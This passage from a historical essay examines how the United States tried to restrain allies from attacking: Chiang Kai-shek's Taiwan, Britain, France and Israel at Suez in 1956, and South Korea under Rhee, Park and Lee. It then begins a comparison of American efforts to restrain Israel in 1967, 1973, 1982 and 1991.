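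But Cline found Chiang "deadly serious" in 1962, and his staff kept preparing in secret. The Harvard Crimson's *Official JFK Papers Released Cite Need* describes a memorandum to Kennedy from September 1963, the same month as the eighteen-month promise, in which Chiang detailed his intention to invade. On 6 August 1965, the Chinese navy sank two Nationalist warships off the mainland coast. When Chiang Ching-kuo met William Bundy that September, the agenda covered both the clash and consultation between the two governments, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1965). On the same trip, Chiang Ching-kuo brought Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, a plan to seize five provinces in southwestern China, which Washington turned down. The defeat at sea probably discouraged Taiwan's planners as much as American advice did.

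Cha reads the 1954 treaty as a way to control Chiang, and the documents support him on its design. NSC 5429/3, a 1954 policy paper, paired the treaty with "safeguards against Chinese Nationalist offensive action except by joint agreement", and Dulles described the result to Eisenhower in almost the same terms. The documents give less support to the idea that control was the main reason for signing. Taipei proposed the pact, Robertson used it to make the UN cease-fire easier to accept, and the Joint Chiefs wanted Taiwan for its place in the island chain that runs south from Japan. Control may have been the condition Washington attached to a treaty it wanted for other reasons. The 1958 crisis also showed the limits of that control, since Chiang drew American warships into defending islands the treaty didn't cover.

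A harder objection for Cha is that Chiang may have been unable to do what the treaty forbade. This is persuasive for a successful invasion, but American officials also worried about a failed one. Drumright feared a risky adventure in 1962, and Taiwan already had enough ships to land a division on the mainland, even if that division would have been defeated. Chiang could have hoped that such a defeat would force Washington to rescue him. American restraint more plausibly prevented this smaller attack than a successful invasion.

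## The Suez invasion of 1956, hidden from Washington and then reversed

Britain and France had their own ships and aircraft when they invaded Egypt in the autumn of 1956, whereas Chiang Kai-shek would have needed American ones to invade China. Israel, which attacked first, had bought its newest jets from France. Washington therefore could not stop the three countries by withholding equipment. Eisenhower and Dulles argued against force for three months and failed to prevent it, but by March 1957 American pressure had helped make all three withdraw.

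The dispute began on 26 July 1956, when President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. More than half of Western Europe's oil came through the canal, as Averre notes in *70 years after the Suez Crisis, America learns the limits* (2026). Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wanted to regain control of the canal and remove Nasser from power. French leaders also wanted Nasser removed, because he supported the revolt against French rule in Algeria.

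Israel's motive was closer to prevention. Shlaim (1997) writes in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* that the Israeli chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, had pressed for a "preventive war" ever since Nasser announced a large purchase of Czech arms in September 1955. Shlaim finds no sign that Israel faced a serious threat of Egyptian attack in October 1956, so the invasion was not pre-emptive. Jackson, Hirsch and colleagues note in *Book Review Roundtable* that Israeli intelligence had grown less worried about the Czech arms by then. But Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion saw a rare chance to fight Nasser with two larger powers as allies.

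### Objections without a penalty

American officials opposed force from the first week, though often in words that left room for it later. On 29 July Dulles told Eisenhower that they were right to play down force "particularly at this juncture", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania* (1956). Two days later Dulles flew to London with a letter from the president to Eden. According to the source notes in the U.S. State Department's *The London Tripartite Conversations, July 29–August 2*, Eisenhower rewrote a page of the letter just before the flight because he thought the first version hinted too strongly at a special session of Congress, which he would have needed before committing American forces.

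Washington offered diplomacy as an alternative to war. In August a conference in London produced an eighteen-nation plan for international operation of the canal, which Nasser rejected. Dulles then proposed a users' association, through which the shipping countries would organize their own passage and collect the tolls. A second London conference considered this proposal in September, and the dispute went to the UN Security Council in October. These efforts delayed the attack. In a 31 October address, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, Eisenhower said that some allies had wanted to use force immediately in July and that American advice had prevailed for weeks, even months.

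Eden was open about his preparations at first. In *Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*, Eden (1956) told the president on 27 August that Britain and France were continuing them. Eisenhower replied on 2 September, in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, that "from this point onward our views on this situation diverge". He warned that American opinion rejected force, that Western Europe's economy could not long survive a war and the loss of Middle Eastern oil, and that an attack would unite much of Asia and Africa against the West. He doubted that Congress would approve even minor support. He agreed that Nasser deserved a setback, and objected mainly to using the canal as the occasion for it. He did not tell Eden in the letter what the United States would do to Britain if it attacked.

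The British Treasury had the most reason to ask where Washington stood. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, knew that a war could set off a run on the pound that Britain would need American help to stop. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, describes how Macmillan sounded out the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, in Washington in late September. Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan went home confident that his American friends would support sterling.

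### The secret agreement at Sèvres

By early October Britain and France had forces ready but no acceptable excuse for using them. On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, visited Eden at his country house and suggested one. Israel would attack Egypt near the canal, and Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two armies and protect the waterway. Eden was delighted. His foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, was negotiating with Egypt at the United Nations and at first rejected the idea, but Eden persuaded him within a day.

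British, French and Israeli representatives settled the details between 22 and 24 October in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris. Ben-Gurion did not want Israel to look like the aggressor while Britain posed as peacemaker, and he feared that Egyptian bombers would hit Israeli cities before his partners joined in. France offered fighter squadrons and ships to protect Israel, and Britain agreed to move sooner than it had first proposed. The protocol that the three governments' representatives signed on 24 October set out a timetable:

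- On the evening of 29 October, Israel would launch a large attack toward the canal.
- On 30 October, Britain and France would call on both sides to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal. They would also require Egypt to accept a temporary occupation of key positions, a condition they expected it to refuse.
- Early on 31 October, if Egypt had refused, British and French forces would attack it. Israel would not have to comply either.

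Another article bound all three governments to strict secrecy. Eden had not expected a written record, and the next day he sent two officials back to Paris to have every copy destroyed. The French refused, and Ben-Gurion had already flown home with his. Eden destroyed the British copy and confirmed the deal in a vague letter to the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, that the Foreign Office never saw. The French foreign ministry as an institution did not know about the meeting either, so most of the officials American diplomats dealt with had nothing to reveal.

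### What Washington knew, and when

American intelligence picked up parts of the plan, which Eisenhower described to Eden on 30 October in another *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*. Washington had learned that France was giving Israel more aircraft than it admitted. Late in the previous week, Israel's mobilization had begun to look more than defensive, and Eisenhower had sent Ben-Gurion a note of caution. He repeated it on 28 October, when American officials noticed a huge jump in communications between Paris and Tel Aviv and concluded that France and Israel were probably planning something together.

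American officials did not suspect Britain. On the evening of 29 October, after Israel had attacked, the American ambassador to the UN asked his British colleague to help bring the case before the Security Council. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 1950 to act against any violation of the frontiers between Israel and its neighbors. The British ambassador replied that the promise was ancient history and that London would accept no action against Israel. Eisenhower was astonished, and asked Eden to explain what was happening between the allies. When his message reached London on the afternoon of 30 October, Eden was already announcing the ultimatum in the House of Commons.

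The American warnings therefore came too late and went to the wrong government. Eisenhower first cautioned Ben-Gurion after the signing at Sèvres, and he never specifically warned Eden about the plan because he did not know Eden was part of it.

### Pressure on sterling and oil

Britain and France vetoed an American resolution in the Security Council, so Washington took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 2 November the Assembly voted overwhelmingly for a cease-fire and a withdrawal of forces. British and French paratroopers landed at Port Said three days later, and the main force came ashore on 6 November. The British cabinet agreed to a cease-fire that day, and the fighting stopped at midnight.

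Britain had promised to hold the pound at $2.80, so the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars whenever holders sold. The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it expected markets to read anything less as a sign of devaluation. The blogger eoinaldo, in *A War on Two Fronts*, gives reserve losses of $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. He dates the last loss to the first few days of November, but it appears to be the total for the month. The war itself frightened holders of sterling, so the United States could put pressure on Britain simply by refusing a rescue.

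Macmillan had hoped to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where any large loan depended on American support. He thought the cease-fire would be enough to get it, but Washington also wanted the troops out of Egypt. Humphrey told the British they would get help when they were "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Macmillan could not wait long, because on 4 December he would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On 3 December the government said it would withdraw, and it set a deadline of 22 December. Humphrey promptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF and arrange another $739 million on stand-by, far more than the British had expected.

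Oil gave Washington similar leverage, because the fighting closed the canal and Western Europe then needed American help to replace the lost supplies. MacArthur (1956) recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* that American officials considered oil one of their best cards and agreed to "play hard-to-get" until the Europeans came to them. By 11 December Europe's oil consumption had fallen by 15 to 20 percent, according to the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation (1956), although by then Britain had promised to withdraw and more American oil was on its way.

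The cease-fire had other causes besides American pressure. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, many British voters opposed the war, and Egypt and Israel had stopped fighting, which left no armies to separate. The withdrawal in December is better evidence of American influence, because Humphrey made it a condition for financial help and the British met it just before the date they needed the money.

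France was less exposed. Boughton notes that the franc was not convertible and that speculation against it hardly mattered. French leaders wanted to continue but could not without Britain, which had "caved in", as Shlaim puts it in The Irish Times' *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*. Washington stopped the joint operation by pressuring Britain, which was both indispensable to it and short of dollars.

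### Israel's withdrawal in 1957

Israel took longer to withdraw. At Sèvres its delegation had asked to annex the eastern part of the Sinai Peninsula, and by 5 November its army held almost all of Sinai. Eisenhower urged withdrawal in a letter of 7 November, part of the exchange over terms in *The Sinai-Suez Campaign* (Eisenhower and Ben-Gurion, 1956). The next day Ben-Gurion agreed in principle to withdraw once a UN force was in place. But in early 1957 Israeli troops still held the Gaza Strip and the coast beside the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. In February Eisenhower spoke publicly of UN pressure on Israel, although Senate leaders of both parties opposed sanctions, and Israel withdrew in March.

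In return for withdrawing, Israel got a UN promise of free passage through the canal and the straits, according to the Center for Israel Education's *October 29, 1956*. UN troops also took over the positions beside the straits. Ben-Gurion had told the British and French at Sèvres that the straits were Israel's own Suez Canal, so the arrangement gave him much of what he wanted without the territory. Britain gave in to get money it urgently needed, while Israel also got a substitute for part of what it had fought for.

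### Why the same patron failed and then succeeded

The United States had the same financial power over Britain in September as in November. Of Pressman's three conditions for a strong ally to use its power, the one about deception best explains why Washington failed to restrain Britain in the last two weeks of October. It does not explain the failure in August and September, when Eden had told Eisenhower that the preparations were continuing and Eisenhower still threatened no penalty for an attack.

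Pressman's condition about a patron's highest aims helps to explain the change. In September the quarrel was about how to handle Nasser, whom Washington also disliked. By the end of October Soviet troops were fighting a revolution in Hungary, and Dulles lamented to Eisenhower that the attack on Egypt put the West "in the same pasture", according to notes in the U.S. State Department's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*. Eisenhower also feared that Egypt would ask Moscow for help. Washington now had much more at stake, and it was angrier because its allies had deceived it. The election might have held Eisenhower back, but he won it easily on 6 November, and Klingaman argues in *The Suez Crisis and the American Presidential Election of 1956* that the crisis helped him.

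The third condition, united leadership, explains less. Eisenhower and Dulles both opposed an attack throughout, though they did not always sound opposed to one. The emphasis on communication in Pressman's thesis fits the case better, because the British did not understand how far Washington would go until Humphrey refused them money.

### Would a clearer threat have prevented it?

Historians have criticized the American signals on two grounds. Galen Jackson, introducing the roundtable, thinks they were too permissive. Dulles once told the French that if Nasser rejected the terms after a real diplomatic effort, there would be a basis for "a strong action" that the United States would support, though he later changed his position. Jackson cites the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks everyone seems to have misjudged how strongly and quickly Washington would react. Jackson concludes that the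 administration could probably have done more to prevent the war.

*The Suez Crisis and the Fog of Diplomacy* (Hirsch 2019) describes how Dulles made diplomacy look hopeless in early October by saying publicly that there were "no teeth" in the users' plan and that the United States would take a somewhat independent line on colonial questions. In the account Hirsch reviews, this was in some ways the final blow for Eden, who already disliked Dulles and felt isolated. The two criticisms fit together because Dulles had weakened the alternative to force, and nobody in Washington had told the British what consequences they would face if they attacked.

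A private threat to Macmillan in September would probably have stopped this invasion. He would have learned before the war what he found out in November. The French and Israelis needed British bombers to destroy the Egyptian air force, so they never threatened to go ahead without Britain. Eden might still have dismissed the threat. Engelsberg Ideas' *Britain's Suez catastrophe* traces his mistake to a belief, largely untested since 1940, that the American alliance was enough to keep Britain a great power. The threat would also have given Britain time to borrow from the IMF before the fighting, and if Nasser had heard of it, he would have had less reason to compromise.

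Israel is the harder case, because Ben-Gurion did not need a clearer warning. He had originally wanted the United States to know about the war beforehand, and he attacked even though he predicted that the Americans would force Israel to withdraw without sending a single soldier, perhaps by stopping loans and fundraising. An ally may accept having to give back some gains if it expects to keep others, such as a damaged enemy or a closer alliance.

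American pressure could not reverse some of those gains. At Sèvres Shimon Peres, the director-general of Israel's defense ministry, also got French leaders to agree to build a nuclear reactor at Dimona. Shlaim describes the agreement as a bonus, since Ben-Gurion had already decided to fight. In 1957 France supplied a reactor with twice the promised capacity. Eisenhower could get Sinai back for Egypt because Israeli soldiers were still there and could leave. It took him five weeks to get Britain's promise to withdraw and about four months to get Israel out. The air strikes on reactors in 1981 and 2007 were over in minutes, and no withdrawal could restore the buildings. After a strike like that, a patron can only punish its ally, compensate the victim or try to prevent another attack.

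## How Washington restrained South Korea, 1953–1968

An American general directed most of South Korea's army, whereas the United States had no authority over the forces that attacked Egypt at Suez. South Korean troops had come under the American-led UN Command early in the Korean War, and they stayed under it after the armistice of July 1953. Washington relied on this arrangement to hold back President Syngman Rhee, who wanted to march north and reunify Korea, and later President Park Chung Hee, who wanted to retaliate after North Korean commandos tried to kill him in January 1968.

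The 1968 crisis concerned retaliation and strikes on the raiders' training camps, not a rival's growing power. Park believed that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, meant to take over the South by 1970, and he argued that waiting would make the next attack more damaging. But he mainly wanted to punish the last raid and stop the next one. The case is therefore a better guide to restraining an angry ally than to restraining one that has planned a preventive attack.

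### Rhee, Everready and the treaty

Rhee opposed the armistice because it would leave Korea divided, and American commanders feared that he would pull his army out of the UN Command and fight on alone. In May 1953 Maxwell Taylor, the head of the US Eighth Army, drew up a contingency plan called Everready. In *Paper Submitted by the Commanding General of the United States Eighth Army* (1953), Taylor wrote that the plan was meant to protect UN forces and the armistice if the command's operational control of South Korean troops weakened or broke down. Operational control is the authority to deploy forces and assign their missions, but not to recruit, pay or promote them, so Rhee still chose his own generals.

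At the end of May the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to let the UN Command set up a military government in South Korea. Collins (1953), in *The Chief of Staff United States Army (Collins)*, passed this decision to the UN commander, Mark Clark, but left him free to take other steps to protect his troops. A separate message sent at the same time gave instructions for offering Rhee a bilateral security pact. Rhee was still not satisfied, and in June he released some 27,000 Korean prisoners of war who did not want to return to the North, just after the negotiators at Panmunjom had settled what would happen to them. Korean guards let the prisoners go, although the UN Command was formally responsible for the camps.

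Washington chose the pact over Everready but kept the plan in reserve, and American forces never carried it out. A version revised after the armistice, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, allowed the Eighth Army to dismiss disloyal South Korean commanders, cut off supplies, ground the air force and bomb selected ammunition dumps. The army could also take "dissident military and civilian leaders" into custody, a phrase broad enough to include Rhee.

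The treaty gave Washington a gentler way to keep control. In August 1953 Rhee agreed to leave his forces under the UN Command until the treaty was ratified. Given the Senate's calendar, this ruled out independent action until at least January 1954, according to Bang's Japanese-language study, *The Formation of American Policy toward Korea after the Armistice*. When Vice President Richard Nixon visited Seoul that autumn, Rhee promised him not to act alone.

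On 17 November 1954 the United States and South Korea initialed an Agreed Minute. It provided up to $700 million in economic and military aid for that fiscal year, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea, Volume XV, Part 2*. In return, South Korea would keep its forces under the UN Command's operational control while the command had responsibilities for the country's defense. The notes Dulles exchanged with Taiwan a few weeks later also required American consent to an attack, but they did not put an American in charge of Chiang's troops. The Korean bargain comes close to Cha's idea of an alliance built for control, although Rhee had wanted the treaty and received substantial aid with it.

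### The Blue House raid and the *Pueblo*

On the night of 17 January 1968, thirty-one North Korean officers with orders to kill Park cut through the border fence in the US 2nd Infantry Division's sector, within thirty meters of a manned American position. Two days later they ran into four woodcutters, lectured them on communism and let them go, and the woodcutters went to the police. The raiders still reached Seoul, dressed as South Korean soldiers. On 21 January police stopped them about 800 meters from the Blue House, Park's residence, and a gunfight broke out. *A Continuous Nightmare*, a military history of the crisis, puts the number killed in the raid and the manhunt that followed at 68 South Koreans and three Americans.

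On 23 January North Korean forces seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, off the port of Wonsan. They killed one crewman and captured eighty-two. Washington responded much more forcefully to the seizure than to the raid. It moved the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* toward Korea, called up more than 14,000 reservists, and eventually sent almost 200 combat aircraft.

South Korea's defense minister was angry when an American officer briefed him about the *Pueblo* the same evening, according to Bonesteel (1968), *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United Nations Command*. He complained that after the Blue House raid, an attempt to kill South Korea's president, the Americans had done little but call a meeting at Panmunjom. Yet he said they had flown in fighter-bombers for their own ship without telling Seoul and seemed ready to risk war. Richard Ericson, the embassy's political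 counselor, later recalled in ADST's *Blue House Raid* that South Koreans thought of the *Pueblo* as a sideshow, while most Americans had barely heard of the raid.

General Charles Bonesteel, the American general who headed the UN Command, at first wanted to give Kim Il-sung a nuclear ultimatum to return the USS Pueblo. President Lyndon Johnson chose to negotiate for the crew, partly because the United States was already fighting in Vietnam, where the Communists began the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968. The talks at Panmunjom were secret and excluded South Korea, which made President Park Chung-hee even angrier.

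On 24 January Park told the American ambassador, William Porter, that he would not retaliate alone "at this point", but that another attack would make retaliation inevitable. Porter's account, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State* (1968), also records Park's complaint that Washington worried more about South Korean reprisals than about getting satisfaction from the North. Park said that six centers were training 2,400 more men for similar raids, and that he wanted to destroy them all in one blow. Porter thought he had the assurance he needed, but only until the next incident.

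Park promised restraint before Washington had offered him anything new. This weakens the case that the later aid and threats stopped an immediate reprisal, although Park may have expected a reward for his restraint. Over the next two weeks his promise looked less secure. *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, United States Forces, Korea (Bonesteel)* describes Park as almost irrationally obsessed with striking the North. The chief of the South Korean air force feared that the Blue House would order him to bomb it alone, which he thought would be suicidal.

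Bonesteel blamed Washington for much of this. South Korean leaders knew the Americans were making contingency plans, but not what the plans were or when the Americans might use them. They feared both that Washington would give in to the North and that it would start a war before they had time to protect their own people. This uncertainty was making Park more inclined to act alone. Snyder's argument that vagueness gives a patron more control over its ally depends on the opposite reaction, with the ally becoming cautious when it is unsure of support.

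### What Park wanted from Vance

Johnson sent Cyrus Vance, a former deputy secretary of defense, to Seoul from 11 to 15 February. South Korea's foreign minister had asked for a special envoy, but the State Department had hesitated because it thought the visit might start rumors that Washington was planning military action.

Johnson had already tried to calm Park with weapons. In a letter that Porter delivered on 8 February, he added $100 million to that year's military aid (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*). He also listed items he had earlier offered in return for more Korean troops in Vietnam, including two destroyers, twelve helicopters and $32 million worth of equipment for catching infiltrators. American officials considered spending about $60 million of the new money on eighteen F-4 fighters to impress the Korean public.

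Park welcomed the aid but said that a military buildup alone was useless against someone like Kim. Porter reported in another *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State* that Park thought the South would suffer more if it waited for an attack than if it took "preventive measures". Because Park expected more raids soon, his argument was closer to one for pre-emption than for prevention. Porter suggested that Washington might have to repeat the warning it had once given Rhee.

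South Korean officials told the embassy on 10 February what they hoped to get from Vance. Their requests appear in a further *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State* (1968):

- South Korean commanders should be able to use their troops against infiltrators without first asking the UN commander, and to pursue them across the border.
- The two allies should announce that they would punish further raids, and should carry out the threat the next time. The guerrillas' training camps would make suitable targets.
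- Washington should state that the president could send American forces into combat without waiting for Congress.

The last request concerned the defense treaty, under which each side would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Korean officials believed that the Philippines had a firmer promise and wanted one too. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk (1968) told Vance to reply that the president had no power to change the treaty. Rusk also told him not to present the mood in Congress as a direct threat from one president to another, but said he could be "very tough indeed" in explaining how hard it would be for Johnson to maintain support for South Korea if Koreans behaved recklessly.

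### The automatic response

Vance first met Park on 12 February, for five and a half hours. Park argued that Kim respected only counterforce and that retaliation would not lead to war. He wanted a public statement that the allies would answer any future violation of the armistice immediately. He thought the Soviet Union and China would stay out. Vance told him the American judgment was very different.

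The next day Vance told the cabinet why he was refusing a guarantee. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State* on that meeting, he had tried to define in advance how serious a raid must be to justify a response that risked war, and had concluded that nobody could. He said the allies should therefore consult after each incident and decide together. An automatic response would have allowed a few dozen North Korean infiltrators to bring the United States into a war, and would have given South Korea a reason to provoke North Korea.

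The Korean ministers persisted, submitting a draft joint defense declaration and a set of "agreed minutes" and proposing a secret understanding that would have committed the United States to retaliate automatically. Vance reported in *Memorandum From Cyrus R. Vance to President Johnson* that he had rejected all three. He also turned down most of Park's requests for equipment, which included six squadrons of F-4s and four new airfields and would have cost about $1.5 billion. The two sides exchanged letters that only acknowledged Park's requests. Vance promised nothing for that year beyond Johnson's $100 million, but he recommended raising basic military aid from $160 million a year to $200 million or $210 million, starting in fiscal 1969.

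American officials also made threats, mostly to the people around Park. Bonesteel told the South Korean Joint Chiefs that if their country attacked alone, he would have to recommend withdrawing American troops. When Prime Minister Chung Il-kwon said on 14 February that the National Assembly might force the government to bring its troops home from Vietnam, Vance answered that the United States would then take its own troops out of Korea. Porter (1968), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*, wrote that Chung "gasped, sputtered" and left to fetch Park's chief secretary, Yi Hu-rak. In an interview the following year (*Secretary Cyrus R. Vance*), Vance recalled that Johnson had sent Park a message that Washington would re-evaluate the whole relationship if South Korea moved north without full consultation.

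In the same private session, Chung and Yi urged Vance to be firm and tell Park that an attack would wreck the economy and put American support at risk. Vance thought that almost nobody in the government was willing to challenge Park directly, so an American envoy could deliver a warning that Park's own advisers would not. Pressman's condition of united leadership applies to the patron, but division within the South Korean government also helped Washington restrain Park.

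The communiqué took ten hours of argument over wording, and on the last morning Park still objected to issuing one at all. The governments released it on 15 February. It committed them to consult whenever South Korea's security was threatened and provided for meetings between their defense ministers.

Vance told Johnson that Park would not retaliate for the Blue House raid or the *Pueblo*, and would consult before responding to another serious attack. But Park would not promise to take American advice. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of the President’s Meeting With Cyrus R. Vance*, Vance warned that the Koreans would treat such consultations as "only formalities" and then act. Some accounts describe a broader promise; in *A Continuous Nightmare*, Park had to vow not to go north in exchange for the American equipment.

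### What operational control could and could not do

Formally, the UN commander could stop a large attack by refusing to order or permit it. South Korean commanders needed his approval to use combat troops even against infiltrators inside their own country, and their soldiers had to stop at the border. General Bonesteel, the UN commander, could not approve a cross-border reprisal without President Johnson's consent.

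In practice, operational control was most useful because it gave Bonesteel close contact with the South Korean generals, who told him what Park had ordered and delayed carrying it out. Vance told Johnson that Park issued "all sorts of orders" when he was drinking, and that the generals waited until the next morning and dropped the orders if he did not mention them again. An American ambassador would have had trouble learning about such orders in time, let alone finding officers willing to delay them. The service chiefs had reason to help because they understood that South Korea could not survive without American support.

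But their loyalty to the command had limits. One general told Bonesteel that a unilateral attack terrified him, but that he would have to obey if the order came. Bonesteel only hoped that the service chiefs would refuse such an order, and he did not expect them to refuse after a violent North Korean provocation. He admitted that his other precautions could not be completely reliable. Taylor had planned for the same problem fifteen years earlier, when he wrote the Everready plan in case South Korean forces stopped obeying the UN Command.

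Park's government could also use forces that the Americans did not supervise. The defense minister, Kim Sung-eun, personally controlled special units that secretly raided the North about twice a month. Most of the cabinet did not know about the raids until Vance brought them up. In November 1967 a twelve-man team had apparently blown up a North Korean division headquarters and returned without losing anyone. Vance suggested to the ministers that some of the North's more serious attacks might have been retaliation for the raids. He found no evidence that the raids had made Kim Il Sung more cautious.

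American officials had suspected these raids for months. In October 1967, after Bonesteel heard that Seoul was planning more, Vice President Hubert Humphrey told the South Korean prime minister not to act without consulting the UN Command. The prime minister did not respond, according to records published with the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1967). Vance later gave Johnson a list of eleven raids between 26 October and December. The warning had no visible effect, as Pressman would expect of advice alone. The raids also needed little American help, whereas an open attack on the North would have needed a great deal.

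Washington had some reason not to investigate South Korea's covert raids too closely. It was publicly accusing North Korea of about 570 border violations, and Rusk worried that news of the raids would damage that case. When General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the Americans could not even prove the raids had happened, Johnson replied, "I would just as soon not prove it." A patron that avoids learning about its ally's covert attacks can deny responsibility for them but has a harder time stopping them.

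Bonesteel proposed joint control of the raids. He argued that a secret program run by both countries could show the North that its territory was not a safe base for further attacks. The program would have replaced open retaliation, much like the small airdrops Washington discussed with Chiang in 1962. It would also have made the United States responsible for raids that it could still claim to know little about.

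Operational control brought Washington blame as well as influence. The commandos had crossed a sector that Americans were guarding, so Park held the United States partly responsible for the attempt on his life. The rules that stopped his army from pursuing raiders into the North also made Americans the obvious people to blame when raiders got through. If South Korea started a war, Washington had little chance of staying out. American troops held two of the most likely invasion routes, and Vance counted some 12,000 American civilians in the country, most of them near Seoul.

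### Korean troops in Vietnam

Park had leverage too, because about 50,000 South Korean soldiers were fighting in Vietnam. Porter wrote in November 1967 that Seoul saw them as an "Alladin's Lamp" that could grant all its wishes. Washington wanted more troops, and in December Park agreed to provide another light division. Johnson promised to be as forthcoming as possible about Park's requests for equipment.

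After the Blue House raid, Korean newspapers and officials began to ask whether the country's troops in Vietnam should come home. Losing them during the Tet Offensive would have hurt Johnson badly. On 6 February he asked that Porter make clear to Park that the new arms depended on keeping the Korean force in Vietnam at its existing size. He also wanted Vance to ask for the extra division while in Seoul. Rusk thought Vance already had enough to settle, and Johnson gave up the idea "most reluctantly".

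Vance's threat to withdraw American troops from Korea if Park pulled his own out of Vietnam worked partly because it was credible. Rusk had pointed out that only an American division from Korea could replace a Korean division leaving Vietnam, so Park could not bring his men home without losing American soldiers who protected him from the North. A threat to leave South Korea over a reprisal would have been harder to believe, since Washington had defended the country for seventeen years and lost more than 33,000 Americans in battle there. The prime minister took the Vietnam threat seriously, and Park personally assured Vance that he would not withdraw his forces.

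The troops in Vietnam helped Park get weapons but did not win him permission to retaliate. He and his generals spent well over a third of the first $100 million on F-4s, although Bonesteel would have preferred more fencing, radios and night-vision equipment. A patron that gives an ally attack aircraft in return for restraint may calm it for now but make it harder to restrain later. Vance had seen this danger when he asked how far Washington should build up South Korea's ability to strike the North.

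In April Park met Johnson in Honolulu and was disappointed that Johnson would not revise the treaty or promise much more aid. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Information Cable From the Central Intelligence Agency* (1968) reported that Park felt unable to send more combat troops to Vietnam in the foreseeable future. Johnson kept the South Korean troops already there but did not get the additional division.

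### Raids after 1968, and Yeonpyeong

Vance had warned Johnson that South Korea was planning another raid across the border by March. That spring its air force also began training 31 men, later known as Unit 684, on the island of Silmido to kill Kim Il-sung. The plan closely resembled the Blue House raid, and Park's promise to consult had not stopped his government from preparing it. The government never sent the men. In August 1971 they mutinied, killed most of their guards and fought their way into Seoul, where most of them died.

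North Korea tested Park's promise again in the autumn of 1968, when about 120 commandos landed on the South's east coast. South Korean forces spent weeks hunting them down, but Park did not openly attack the North. He had told the Americans that another serious raid would make retaliation inevitable, so either their pressure still mattered or he had exaggerated his intentions. His prime minister and the service chiefs had seen the danger of attacking alone, though other generals boasted of chasing raiders to the Chinese border. American money also helped build better defenses, which gave Park another way to respond.

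A later test came on 23 November 2010, when North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. Washington had returned peacetime operational control to Seoul in 1994, so President Lee Myung-bak could respond without an American general's permission. Marines on the island fired back within about fifteen minutes. Robert Gates, then the American defense secretary, wrote in his memoir *Duty* that South Korea's original plans for retaliation called for both aircraft and artillery, and that Washington considered them disproportionate. He, President Barack Obama, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Admiral Mike Mullen spent several days calling their counterparts, and Seoul did not go beyond artillery fire.

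Most of these calls took place after the marines had returned fire, so the Americans can only have influenced what came next. Lee also had his own reasons to avoid a war within artillery range of Seoul. Washington gave him a visible alternative by sending the carrier *George Washington* to exercise with his navy five days after the attack. In December South Korea held a live-fire drill on Yeonpyeong despite Northern threats, and the North did not respond.

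The US and South Korean militaries signed a joint plan in March 2013 for responding to North Korean provocations. It gave Seoul some of the advance planning that Park had wanted from Vance, and gave Washington a say in how strong the response would be.

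## Why American restraint of Israel worked in 1973 and 1991 but not in 1967 or 1982

The United States never had the formal controls over Israel that it had over Taiwan and South Korea. No treaty required Israel to get American consent before attacking, and no American general commanded Israeli troops. Israel could start a war with the forces it already had, so American influence depended on what Israel would need once the war began, mainly arms, money and support at the United Nations.

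Pressman compares six American attempts to restrain Israel. He counts three successes: Israel did not strike first before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, it ended a small operation in Lebanon in 1977, and it did not retaliate against Iraq in 1991. The three failures concerned Israel's nuclear program in the Kennedy years, the 1967 war and the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. The nuclear dispute was about acquiring weapons, so it is less relevant to stopping an attack.

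Comparing the same two allies each time holds some factors constant, but much else changed between the cases. In 1967 Israel still bought most of its combat aircraft from France, but by 1973 it depended on the United States. The territory Israel captured in 1967 also gave it more room to absorb an attack.

### 1967, 1977 and 1982

In May 1967 Nasser moved his army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, ending the arrangement that had helped persuade Israel to withdraw ten years earlier. Israel attacked on 5 June. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003) calls the strike pre-emptive because Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab attack, although American intelligence agencies did not expect Egypt to attack first.

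In 1967, President Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go alone. His alternative to war was an international naval force to reopen the straits, but few governments would join it. In early June the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, returned from Washington believing that the administration would not seriously object to an attack. Tsoref writes in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol went to war only after getting "hesitating consent" from the Americans. If so, Washington had partly given up on restraining Israel before the war began.

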